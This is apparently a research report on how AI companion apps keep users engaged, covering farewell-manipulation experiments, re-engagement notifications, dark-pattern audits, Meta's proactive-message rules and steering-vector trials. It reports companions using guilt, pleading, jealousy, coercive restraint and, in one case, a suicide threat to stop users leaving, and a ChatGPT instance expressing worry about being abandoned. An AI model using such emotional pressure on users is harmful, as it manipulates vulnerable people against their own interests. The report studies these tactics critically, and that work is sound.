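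Curiosity explained part of the curiosity hook's effect on all three measures. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words under every tactic, but none of the extra time, which the researchers attribute to angry people writing a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, so participants do not appear to have stayed because they liked what was happening. Guilt explained none either, even for the line "I exist solely for you, remember?", which looks designed to produce it. De Freitas and colleagues had partly expected this, since guilt usually depends on an established relationship and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The emotional neglect tactic seems to have reduced curiosity, perhaps because neediness put people off.

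These results are more tentative than the main effect. The researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the feelings, so the link between feelings and behaviour is only a correlation. Participants also gave their ratings after the extra conversation had ended, which could have changed how they remembered their first reaction.

In a summary for an April 2026 talk, De Freitas and colleagues report that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. They call this a cognitive defence. The finding is not in the 2025 paper. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) repeats it when announcing an August talk, but neither source gives figures.

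The conversations themselves give a better sense of what the extra engagement consisted of. The researchers read 250 of them, 50 for each tactic, all from participants who had sent at least one more message. A reply could fall into several categories:

- 75.4% said again that they were leaving
- 42.8% were polite
- 30.5% were curious
- 14.8% objected or showed discomfort

Of the participants who wrote back, three in four were still trying to leave. Much of what the experiment counts as engagement was therefore people saying goodbye again, especially after the premature exit and emotional neglect tactics, when participants sent about one message on average.

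Every participant in the curiosity group's sample showed curiosity, typically with replies like "Sure what is it?", and only 4.1% objected. Restraint drew the most objections, at 32.6%, including "weirdo..." and "Are you threatening me?" When Jessie pleaded, one person replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

More than half of those who received the premature exit or emotional neglect line nevertheless responded politely, as did 43.5% of those whom Jessie had "grabbed". In one conversation, Jessie kept pleading with lines such as "Don't I matter to you at all?", and the participant offered reassurance while repeating that they had to go. Another participant responded to the line about grabbing an arm by suggesting they meet again after eight in the evening. Politeness may explain much of the effect that curiosity and anger do not, but the mediation analysis did not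 include it, so its share is unknown.

### Five minutes or fifteen

The next experiment tested whether an appeal works better after a longer conversation. In June 2025, 1,160 people from a nationally representative US sample talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received either the neutral goodbye or the curiosity hook. The hook again increased messages, words and time by a wide margin. The length of the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

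The curiosity ratings followed the same pattern. On a 100-point scale, the hook raised average curiosity from 50 to 68 after a short conversation and from 52 to 68 after a long one, while expected enjoyment stayed at 56 to 58. De Freitas concluded from the five-minute result that "No one should feel like they're immune to this," according to the Harvard Gazette.

This is the closest thing to a replication so far. The same team used the same chatbot and the same line with a new, better sample of participants. The curiosity hook's effect on an ongoing conversation therefore looks reliable.

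The experiment provides much less evidence about relationships. Ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar companion do not amount to an attachment, and an unfinished sentence can make people curious regardless of who wrote it. The experiment did not test the tactics most likely to depend on a bond, which present the companion as hurt or abandoned. In a 2026 article, De Freitas predicts that attachment would make those tactics stronger, because a user who leaves would be giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who appears to need care. He suggests testing this by first increasing people's attachment, for instance through repeated conversations, but nobody has yet reported doing so. Repeated conversations could also make users easier to lose, because they may have learned that nothing interesting follows "before you go".

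### What the appeals might cost a company

A tactic that keeps users chatting for another minute could still drive them away later. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user of a fictional app, Companiona, says they are leaving and the companion replies with either a neutral line or one of the five tactics. The participants then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

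The average was 46 after the neutral reply, 74 after coercive restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. The averages for premature exit (48) and the curiosity hook (43) did not differ significantly from the neutral one. Participants' willingness to warn others about the app followed much the same order. When asked whether the company deserved to be sued, they gave an average of 37 after coercive restraint and 17 after either the neutral reply or the curiosity hook.

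Of the five tactics, the curiosity hook kept people longest in one experiment and provoked no measurable backlash in the other. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes it especially tempting for companies and worrying for regulators. But hooks made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies in the audit, less than half the share of premature exit, which was far less effective at keeping people. If companies had been selecting these lines for their effect on conversation length, hooks would probably have been more common than premature exit.

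Participants in the last experiment rated all five tactics, including the curiosity hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas's comment to Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a companion uses the hook is therefore a little too strong. Participants seem to have noticed the hook but not minded it enough to want to leave the app or complain.

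These ratings also may not reflect how users behave. Participants judged a fictional app after a single exchange, and even those who saw the neutral reply rated their likelihood of quitting near the middle of the scale. A user with months of history and a paid subscription might tolerate a clingy goodbye, or even like it.

### A longer goodbye and a returning user

The experiments show that a farewell appeal can prolong a conversation by a minute or so, but not that it keeps users, because each participant had one session and the researchers did not measure whether people came back the next day. An extra 82 seconds may give a company time to show another advertisement, but a subscription app gains only if the user becomes more likely to return.

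The setting could have distorted the results in either direction. The participants were paid, and they said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, in words they had not written. Most probably had no need or particular wish to stop, which would make them easier to keep than someone who needs to sleep. They also had no affection for Jessie, which may have made them harder to keep than a devoted user. Some may have kept typing because they thought the task required it, although that would also apply to the neutral group.

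Evidence from people with real attachments is sparse. A few of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed described what happened when they tried to leave an AI partner. One man's companion cheerfully sent him off to school and said it wanted to hear "how it all went" that evening. This doesn't quite fit any of the six tactics, because the companion lets the user go and asks him to come back. Such a goodbye may do more to retain users than anything in the audit.

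Two of the women had wanted to leave for good. One had used Replika for support before an exam and decided to delete it afterwards. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. The other was in a relationship with a character on Character.AI that another user had based on a figure from a novel. The character had become insulting and possessive, and when she tried to break up, it begged her to stay and threatened to kill itself if she left. She ended the relationship anyway, but told the researchers that the threat had left her scared to try another character.

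## What do companions send to users who have gone away, and does it bring them back?

Subscription apps depend on return visits, and re-engagement messages are meant to produce them. Researchers and users have recorded many examples of these messages, but much less is known about whether they work, because the companies hold the data on who came back.

### From an inactivity timer to a locked phone

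Suppose someone chats with a companion every evening for two weeks and then stops. The app's server stores the time of their last message, and a scheduled program compares it with the current time. Once the gap passes a set length, such as 24 hours, the program adds the user to a list of people to contact.

In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, described in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025), only 15% logged on every day and 42% did so a few times a week. A 24-hour trigger would count most of these people as absent during an ordinary week.

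Next, the app chooses which character will send the message. Replika has only one character, but a marketplace app has many and might pick the one the user talked to most. The program then looks through stored facts about the user for something to write about, such as an exam on Friday.

An app can have a language model write the message by giving it the persona instructions, the stored facts and a further instruction, such as to write one friendly sentence to a user who has been away for a day. The model's only information about the absence comes from that instruction, and it was not waiting for the user during that day. An app can also send a template such as "Anna misses you!" without using a model.

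The server passes the text to Apple's or Google's notification service, which displays it if the user has allowed notifications. The app then records whether the user tapped the message, opened the app later or did nothing, and the company can use this to decide what to send next.

Companies rarely publish how such systems work. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe one they built, a companion called Lita that wrote to nine of their colleagues at a Japanese consultancy for about a month. Every three minutes, a program picked a starting point for each user, which could be the recent conversation, a stored memory or a "thought" of Lita's own, and had a language model draft a message. A separate call to the model, with instructions to refuse when in doubt, decided whether to send the draft. Lita ran in the workplace chat program Slack, and its timer did not depend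 on how long a user had been away, so it shows how messages can be drafted and checked but not how a user's absence triggers them.

Lita's records also show that a companion can seem attentive while part of its memory is broken. Because of a software fault, Lita never merged repeated observations about a user's habits, and it discarded 73.6% of those observations. Its users still gave it a middling score for understanding their interests. An app that mentions a user's exam on Friday may therefore have stored only that fact, without keeping track of the user's life.

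### What five apps sent, and what they paid for

In their walk-throughs of Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky, Rauh and colleagues left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message. They do not report the two intervals separately, so it is unclear from their results whether the companions' messages became more frequent or more emotional by the next day.

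All five apps used some form of playing by appointment, a pattern first described in games. Replika, Linky and Paradot did this partly through daily rewards. Linky put its reward on the subscription screen, so users collecting free currency were likely to see the prices too. Nomi and HiWaifu had no daily reward and relied on nudges such as unprompted messages.

Linky sent dozens of notifications a day. Many seemed to come from characters or people the user had never talked to, and most of them were sexually suggestive. Such messages offer a new encounter rather than drawing on an existing relationship. Chen and Hiniker describe a similar practice on dating apps, which have sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them a subscription.

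An app can send push notifications only to users who allow them, so Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for doing so. Users accept this reward before they know what the characters will send. Rauh and colleagues also objected to apps that turned notifications on by default.

Replika's diary gives users a reason to return even if they have turned off notifications. Some entries seemed designed to steer users towards particular topics and encourage them to reveal more about themselves.

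When the researchers said they were about to delete each app, Nomi's plea to stay was the most insistent reply. Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" and Replika asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats". To answer either question, the user has to defend the decision in at least one more message. HiWaifu's character sounded a little hurt but then walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

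Across the five apps, the researchers recorded 276 dark patterns. They sorted these by whether the design manipulated information, manipulated the user's choices or did something that neither category covered:

| App | Information | Choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
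| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

After the sign-up stage, two researchers annotated each app independently and then compared their notes. They disagreed about 23 of the 276 entries (8%), of which four concerned information, eight concerned choices and 11 fell into other categories. Most of the disagreements were about when an ordinary way of increasing use or spending becomes manipulative. Examples included rewards for inviting friends and a character that thanked the user for a purchase.

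These totals are a poor measure of how much pressure each app puts on people to return. Many of the entries concern prices, subscription pages and button sizes. The totals also count places in the interface rather than how often a user sees them, so an app that sends the same kind of notification 30 times a day may score no higher than one that sends it once.

### Messages from an AI partner

The walk-throughs used new accounts, so the characters had no history with the user. Chen and Hiniker instead interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, on platforms that included Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. Thirteen of them also completed a diary, adding screenshots of their chats in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. The study therefore includes companions' actual words as well as users' memories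 of them, although the participants chose which excerpts to share.

One woman had both a Character.AI companion and a human boyfriend. The companion had reacted so jealously to the boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend" in their chats. When she travelled to his city, the companion sent phone notifications including "Hey, where are you?", "why are you with a person and not me right now?" and "I could be better." She disliked the messages but was still in the relationship when the researchers interviewed her. It is impossible to know whether the companion's jealousy made her use the app more.

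A woman who used the Chinese app Maoxiang said her companion sometimes wrote to her unprompted. She suspected the platform was partly trying to get her to chat, but she also felt sorry for the companion. She thought he might need company more than she did, since he could feel "alive" only while they were talking.

Some companions asked for reassurance before the user had gone anywhere. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got busier or better. He asked why it was worried. After an exchange like this, a user who stops using the app could feel that he has broken a promise, even if the app never sends a notification.

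In other cases, the companion withdrew from the user. A woman on the app BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during quarrels, and that she then had to win him back. These arguments used up her free messages and led to a request for payment. The effect on the company's income is much like that of a successful re-engagement message, except that the user pursues the companion.

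The most extreme appeal in the study, a companion's threat of suicide during a breakup, lost the company a user and made her wary of AI relationships in general.

Companions also reward people who come back for other reasons. The woman who had left Replika after her exam logged in again several years later just to look up old chats for the researchers, and her companion greeted her with "it's been so long. I've missed you."

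Replika told users that it missed them even before it could use modern language models. According to Scientific American, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues read nearly 600 of users' Reddit posts about the app from 2017 to 2021. Many users found it unsettling when the app told them that it was lonely and missed them, and some felt guilty that they could not give it more attention. The legal scholar Claire Boine received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after she downloaded Replika. She had not been away and had barely used the app, which suggests that it sends new users a message like this on a schedule.

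Sixteen interviews can show the range of messages companions send, but not how common each kind is. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, and they note that such users may have unusual experiences. Stigma may also have kept others from taking part or affected what participants were willing to share.

### Meta's limits on follow-up messages

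In 2025 Business Insider obtained guidelines for chatbots that Meta was training to message users first. The guidelines came from Alignerr, a data-labelling company that was working on the training and called it Project Omni. The chatbots were characters made with AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating personas on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

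SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) gives the main rules:

- A character may write first only to someone who has sent at least five messages in the past 14 days.
- It may send one follow-up.
- If the user does not answer, it sends nothing more.
- The message has to fit the character's personality and the earlier conversation.
- It should avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user has brought them up.

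Human reviewers checked that the messages were friendly and relevant and followed the rules. Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

The guidelines include a sample message from a film-themed character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The character asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and ends by offering recommendations for a movie night. This is still a retention appeal, and the offer invites a reply. But the character does not claim to have suffered in the user's absence, and a user who ignores the message has little reason to feel guilty.

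The requirement to stop after one unanswered message is the most useful of these limits. It protects people who want to be left alone and doesn't require them to find a setting, whereas on Linky the researchers had to change at least four. The time limit also rules out messages to people who left months ago.

Other parts of the rules are weaker than they look. A user can reach five messages in one short conversation about soundtracks. The news reports do not specify whether the limit of one follow-up applies to each character or to all of them together, so someone who has chatted with six characters could receive six follow-ups. The exception for emotional topics applies to anyone who has raised one, including a user who told a character that they were lonely. Such users would probably find an emotional follow-up hardest to ignore.

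It is unclear whether Meta's characters still send these messages. The company stopped letting people create or edit characters in August 2026, according to an update to its original announcement of AI Studio (Meta, 2024). Existing characters and chats remain active, and the update does not mention follow-up messages. According to Meta's help page for parents, users under 18 can chat only with the company's general assistant, not with AI characters.

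Meta is still pursuing AI that acts without being asked. Its *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". An assistant that can message users about a task has less need to say it missed them, but a reminder about a goal can bring them back just as well.

SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Replika and Character.AI had already experimented with characters that contact users. Most evidence since then about such messages on companion apps comes from outsiders, such as the walk-throughs of November 2025 and the experiences of Chen and Hiniker's participants. Neither source can show what limits, if any, a company has set for itself.

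### Evidence on return rates

No public field experiment seems to have compared how many absent users return after a message in a companion's voice with how many return after a neutral reminder.

The closest evidence concerns how a chatbot talks during conversations. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general assistant from Singapore, to one of two personas for 18 days. A warm, empathetic persona was given to 4,865 users and a concise, neutral one to 4,721. Both personas ran on the same model and could do the same things.

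Users with the warm persona had 8.1% more sessions and exchanged 24.2% more messages with it, which suggests that much of the extra use came from longer conversations rather than more visits. The effect on visits depended on why people had come. The warm persona increased later sessions by 49.4% among users whose opening message was social and by 12.2% among those who began by asking for a task to be done, but made no significant difference among those who had come to learn something.

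This is good evidence that a warm manner can bring people back, particularly those looking for company. The effect on the number of sessions grew during the experiment, so novelty probably wasn't the only cause. But Li and colleagues counted a new session after only 30 minutes without a message, so a "return" could be someone resuming after a short break. They did not test messages to people who had left, and the warm persona was not designed to act hurt or lonely. One of the researchers also works for the company behind the platform.

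Lita sent unprompted messages, but Ikeda and Ishikawa had no comparison group that received only replies, so their study cannot show whether those messages increased use. The participants were their colleagues, who had not sought a companion, and on average they gave a low score to the statement that they would miss talking to Lita.

Another approach is to ask people to rate messages. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) had participants rate prompts that language models wrote for a range of scenarios, with and without personality traits. Ratings can identify the messages people like, but those may not be the ones that bring them back, since a message that makes someone feel guilty could score badly and still get them to return.

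Ordinary notification experiments, which any app company can run, are better suited to measuring returns. Suppose a company sends "I miss you" to 1,000 users who have been away for three days, and 200 of them open the app within a day. Many of those 200 would have come back anyway. If 170 of another 1,000 randomly chosen users return without a message, the message accounts for about 30 of the 200 returns.

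Even that comparison would not show whether the companion's wording mattered, because a plain reminder might have worked as well. To test this, the company would need a third group that receives something like "You have 3 unread messages." If 190 of those users return, then about 20 of the 30 extra returns are due to the reminder and 10 to the companion's wording. But in groups of 1,000, a difference between 19% and 20% could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 25,000 users in each group, which is feasible for a large app but not for most university researchers.

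The choice of whom to contact can also make a message look more effective than it is. Meta's rule selected people who had recently sent at least five messages, and they were probably more likely than most to return without prompting. A high return rate among them would be weak evidence that the follow-up worked.

Experiments can show that notifications increase visits to shopping, fitness or news apps, but they are a poor guide to how users respond to a message from a character they have confided in for a year. These users might respond far more strongly than shoppers do to a discount, or they might have learned to ignore the character's complaints.

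Many notification tests also measure only whether someone opens the app within a day or so. A message may just bring forward a visit the user would have made the next day, leaving the month's total unchanged. Some users may open the app only to turn notifications off. If the company then counts only people who can still receive messages, its later results will leave out those who found them most annoying.

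A log also cannot record why someone returned. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to leave the companion app Kindroid but could not stick to his decision. He attributed this to how lifelike the characters looked when their faces and mouths moved: "I was like, oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid." If the app had sent him a notification that day, his return might well have been logged as a response to it.

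## What changes when the appeal comes from the companion instead of the app?

There are several reasons to expect users to respond differently to a companion's "I miss you" than to a neutral reminder, but people disagree about whether the difference is one of degree or kind. Marketers used guilt long before chatbots existed, so a companion's appeal may just be a more effective version of an old method. If a companion can do things that no mascot or letter can, the difference is one of kind.

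### The sender is what the user came for

When a message comes from the companion itself, it comes from what the user values, so a user who ignores it may feel that they are putting the relationship at risk. By contrast, a customer can ignore a notification from a shoe company without affecting the shoes they want to buy.

Some users value these characters a great deal. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. In another survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, game character, voice assistant or car, though less than a pet. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users also grieve when an update changes a companion's personality.

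Users seem more loyal to the character than to the app. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites a study by Jaime Banks of the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Most users described the event as a death and tried to "rescue" their characters by recreating them on other platforms. A company whose customers feel this way has good reason to have the character ask them to stay or return.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, found that most attachment was to the AI itself, as users experienced it, and a smaller share was to constructed characters with names and backstories. So a general assistant without an elaborate character could have some of the same influence as a companion, at least over the minority of users who become attached to it.

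Psychologists disagree about whether a user's bond with a companion counts as attachment. De Freitas thinks it does, because users seek closeness to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and, on evidence he calls tentative, draw confidence from it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. But an appeal can put pressure on anyone who would mind losing the companion, whatever psychologists call the bond.

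### Refusing someone who seems to need the user

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote about parasocial relationships with broadcast performers. A viewer who tired of a television host could switch off without the host knowing. A companion app records the user's absence, and its character can complain about it.

Such a complaint can work because, as Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000, people apply social rules to computers without thinking. For example, they are polite to computers and confide in one that has "confided" in them. Companions prompt these habits with many more social cues than the desktop computers of the 1990s did.

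Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found a further step among Replika users that they call role-taking, which means considering one's own wishes from the partner's point of view. It is typical of people who are emotionally dependent on someone. People who can't stop playing a game may also carry on despite the harm, but they don't usually worry about how the game feels. Many of the Replika users worried about the character's feelings and felt they had to attend to its needs.

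The evidence comes from 582 Reddit posts by 500 accounts. Posts describing negative experiences outnumbered positive ones by 218 to 144, but the researchers had searched for words such as "depression", "lonely" and "therapy". The posts therefore show that role-taking happens, but they can't establish how common it is among Replika users in general.

Pressing a button in the app can feel like refusing the companion. One person Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had a companion that would suddenly say things like "Please don't forget me". She sometimes pressed "regenerate", which replaces a reply with a new one, and then felt bad because "it feels like I've just erased or ignored what she said".

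De Freitas expects adolescents, and older people who have lost relatives or pets, to be especially vulnerable to such pleas. He overstates how distinctive this appeal to care is when he describes it as largely absent from other objects of attachment. In his own comparison of objects, celebrities, pets, humans and companions, pets and humans have it too, and the virtual pets of the 1990s sickened when their owners neglected them. The comparison does suggest that companions are unusual in combining this appeal with constant availability, empathy and a lack of judgement.

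The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory, because guilt explained none of the extra engagement in the farewell experiment with Jessie, whom participants had just met.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that tested whether a chatbot's manner alone can make people mind leaving it. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

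They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can modify. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, that they could add to the model's own numbers partway through its processing:

h → h + λv

Here h is the model's internal activations, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. The team used five values of λ from −1 to +1. Positive values made the model warmer and more personal, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, while negative values made it cold and formal. Participants could have undone a written instruction, the simpler method, by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

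In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who started, 91% reached the end. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

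The differences below are between the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) and the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
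| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The researchers measured separation distress as sadness at the end of the week. The six-point effect is modest, but their description of relationship-seeking behaviour does not include pleading with users to stay. A farewell appeal from a relationship-seeking chatbot would reach people who were already a little sadder to leave.

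Participants found the AI less appealing over time. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", as it can in addiction. That may be too strong. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, and people may just find a last goodbye sadder than an ordinary one.

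About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it. Combining that behaviour with emotional conversations produced an estimated one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding AI that discussed politics. These estimates depend on the direction of each person's change, not its size, so someone whose sadness barely rose counts the same as someone whose sadness rose sharply.

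At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-session trials.

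Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and overall the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. People seem to show some courtesy even to a machine that offers them no relationship, and to mind when it responds coldly.

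Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and the warmest setting put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak. A companion that constantly declares its longing might therefore keep users less effectively than a moderately affectionate one. The month of conversations with a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

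Each week, participants also had a conversation about whether they would continue with the study. This conversation is the part of the trial closest to a retention appeal, but Kirk and colleagues have left its results for a separate paper.

### What the companion knows and how it phrases the appeal

A companion can mention the exam the user is dreading or the friend who stopped calling. Users readily share such details. Participants in the Kirk trial rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores for sadness, reliance or feeling understood. Companions also encourage this sharing. Hiniker and colleagues found chat logs with lines such as "I'm glad you trust me enough to tell me something personal like that."

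It is less clear that memory strengthens the bond. In their earlier essay *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues expected people to perceive deeper relationships with AI as it became more personalised. Yet giving the model a memory had little effect in the trial. Participants did notice the memory, rating how well the AI seemed to remember them at 84 with it and 33 without. Memory moved them about three points towards seeing the AI as a friend, but it did not make the AI more engaging or likeable.

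Warmth alone may create much of the impression that an AI is personalised. Among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the others. But the trial tested memory in ordinary conversation, not in appeals. Reminding a lonely user of their loneliness just as they are leaving could affect them far more than recalling their job during a chat.

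A language model can also phrase each appeal differently. Learners soon recognise a mascot's standard message and can dismiss it unread, but a companion's next appeal may look like a new thought. An auditor who searches for one fixed sentence would miss most of the variants.

Some people can still learn to recognise such appeals. The woman who pressed "regenerate" complained that her companion pleaded "so often", so she had noticed the pattern even though the wording changed. Participants in the Kirk trial tired of the relationship-seeking AI although it never repeated a script. The two researchers who sorted the farewells in the six-app audit agreed on nearly every reply. New wording probably delays recognition and gets past simple filters, but the underlying tactic stays the same.

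### Warmth and pressure in one sentence

"Just come back whenever you can, I'll be here," one companion wrote. Hiniker and colleagues class this as coaxing, but it is also a kind thing to say to someone who has to leave. A shopper can turn off a shop's notifications and still shop there. A companion's user will find it harder to reject the pressure in a message while accepting the affection, because the same words express both.

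Laestadius and colleagues came to a similar view of Replika as a whole, concluding that the features that help users can also harm them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen, 2026), 16 young adults said their AI relationships had improved their wellbeing and taught them social skills, but also felt like a drug they could not quit.

De Freitas would keep a companion's availability, validation and empathy, and remove simulated distress at parting, guilt appeals and language about restraining the user. He thinks designers can separate the two groups. Flourish already does without the cruder appeals, but "I'll be here" is a harder case because it contains no distress or guilt to remove.

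### The case for a difference in degree

Guilt is an old sales technique. Charities mail people a picture of a hungry child and ask them not to look away, and car salespeople spend an afternoon being friendly so that the customer feels rude for leaving. The salesperson is the closer comparison to an AI companion, because a good one also listens, remembers details, improvises and mixes warmth with pressure. People who sell cosmetics to their friends go further and use a real relationship to make the sale.

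A companion's appeal still differs from a charity's or a human seller's. The child in a charity letter may really be hungry, while nobody suffers if the user closes a companion app. Human sellers can also feel ashamed, whereas a companion can plead with every customer every night without embarrassment. Laestadius and colleagues cite the argument that machines lack the empathy and guilt that restrain people from hurting one another.

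Another objection is that users know what they are talking to. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot cannot care but still feeling connected to it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, also found people who were deeply attached to chatbots while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. An interviewee in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) said of an AI, "to me, this is a real relationship".

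This knowledge weakens the charge of deception, but it doesn't remove the pressure, since users can know this and still have the feeling. The knowledge may also weaken over time. After four weeks, people who used the relationship-seeking versions in the Kirk trial scored about five points higher on believing that AI is actually conscious, though most still did not believe it. A single session had no such effect. Four of Chen's 16 participants suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

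Many users also want affection from their AI. The researchers in the Kirk trials classed 56% of participants as enthusiasts for sociable, humanlike AI and 44% as sceptics, based on preferences they gave beforehand. Some people go further. Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* features a customised version of Claude, in a relationship with a human, that describes itself as "possessive, protective, devoted". Someone who chose such a character may want jealous messages as part of the story, just as some readers choose sad novels.

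This is probably the companies' best argument, and it works well for a scene the user has started. It works less well for a notification that arrives during a meeting, after the user has left the story. Characters in a novel don't object when the reader stops reading. Companies have also blurred the line between fiction and reality themselves. In 2022, Replika's maker told prospective users that the chatbot "genuinely cares about you". Kirk and colleagues also did not ask whether people want an AI that suffers when they are away, which is different from liking a warm one.

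### A sad mascot and a companion's message

Suppose a language-learning app sends a picture of its cartoon mascot crying, with the words "You haven't practised for three days." A companion app sends "I miss you. Did the interview go badly?" to a user who has been away just as long.

| Feature | Mascot | Companion | How much of the difference survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling expressed | Simulated sadness | Simulated longing | None |
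| User's knowledge | Knows it is a cartoon | Usually knows it is software | Little |
| Wording | Usually a template | Can be new each time | Some, though users notice habits |
| Personal details | Practice record | Anything the user has confided | Potentially a lot, but untested |
| Opting out | Turning off notifications stops it | The character can still plead during a chat | Some |
| If the user answers | Nothing happens | The character replies and can keep pleading | Most |
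| What the user came for | Lessons | The character | Most |

Being able to reply turns a single appeal into a negotiation. A learner who sees the mascot only has to decide whether to practise. If a companion's user explains that they were busy, the companion may answer as if hurt, and the user then has to decide again whether to leave.

The last difference is harder to remove through design. A learner who finds the mascot irritating but still wants to speak Spanish can reject its appeal without losing anything they value, while a user who rejects the companion has little reason left to open the app. Nobody has measured how much either difference adds to return rates.

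Whether this is a difference in kind depends on what the companion is compared with. It can do things that a mascot cannot. It does little that is new compared with a persuasive friend who earns a commission, but it reaches millions of people at once and has no feelings of its own at stake. A mascot can also become more like a companion. If the language app let learners chat with its mascot every evening, and some began opening the app for companionship, the mascot's tears would start to affect them as a companion's would.

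## Do these appeals come from instructions, from training or from imitation?

A line such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" has at least four possible sources. The company may have written it or instructed the model to say something similar. The model may have learned it from human dialogue and fiction. Later training may have favoured replies that kept people talking. Or another user may have created a character who hates being left.

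Instructions, training and imitation can combine to produce these appeals. Telling them apart matters in practice because a developer can delete an instruction in minutes, but a habit that comes from training will remain. De Freitas and colleagues, who audited six apps' replies to goodbyes, do not establish where the appeals come from or whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

### Text and rules from the company

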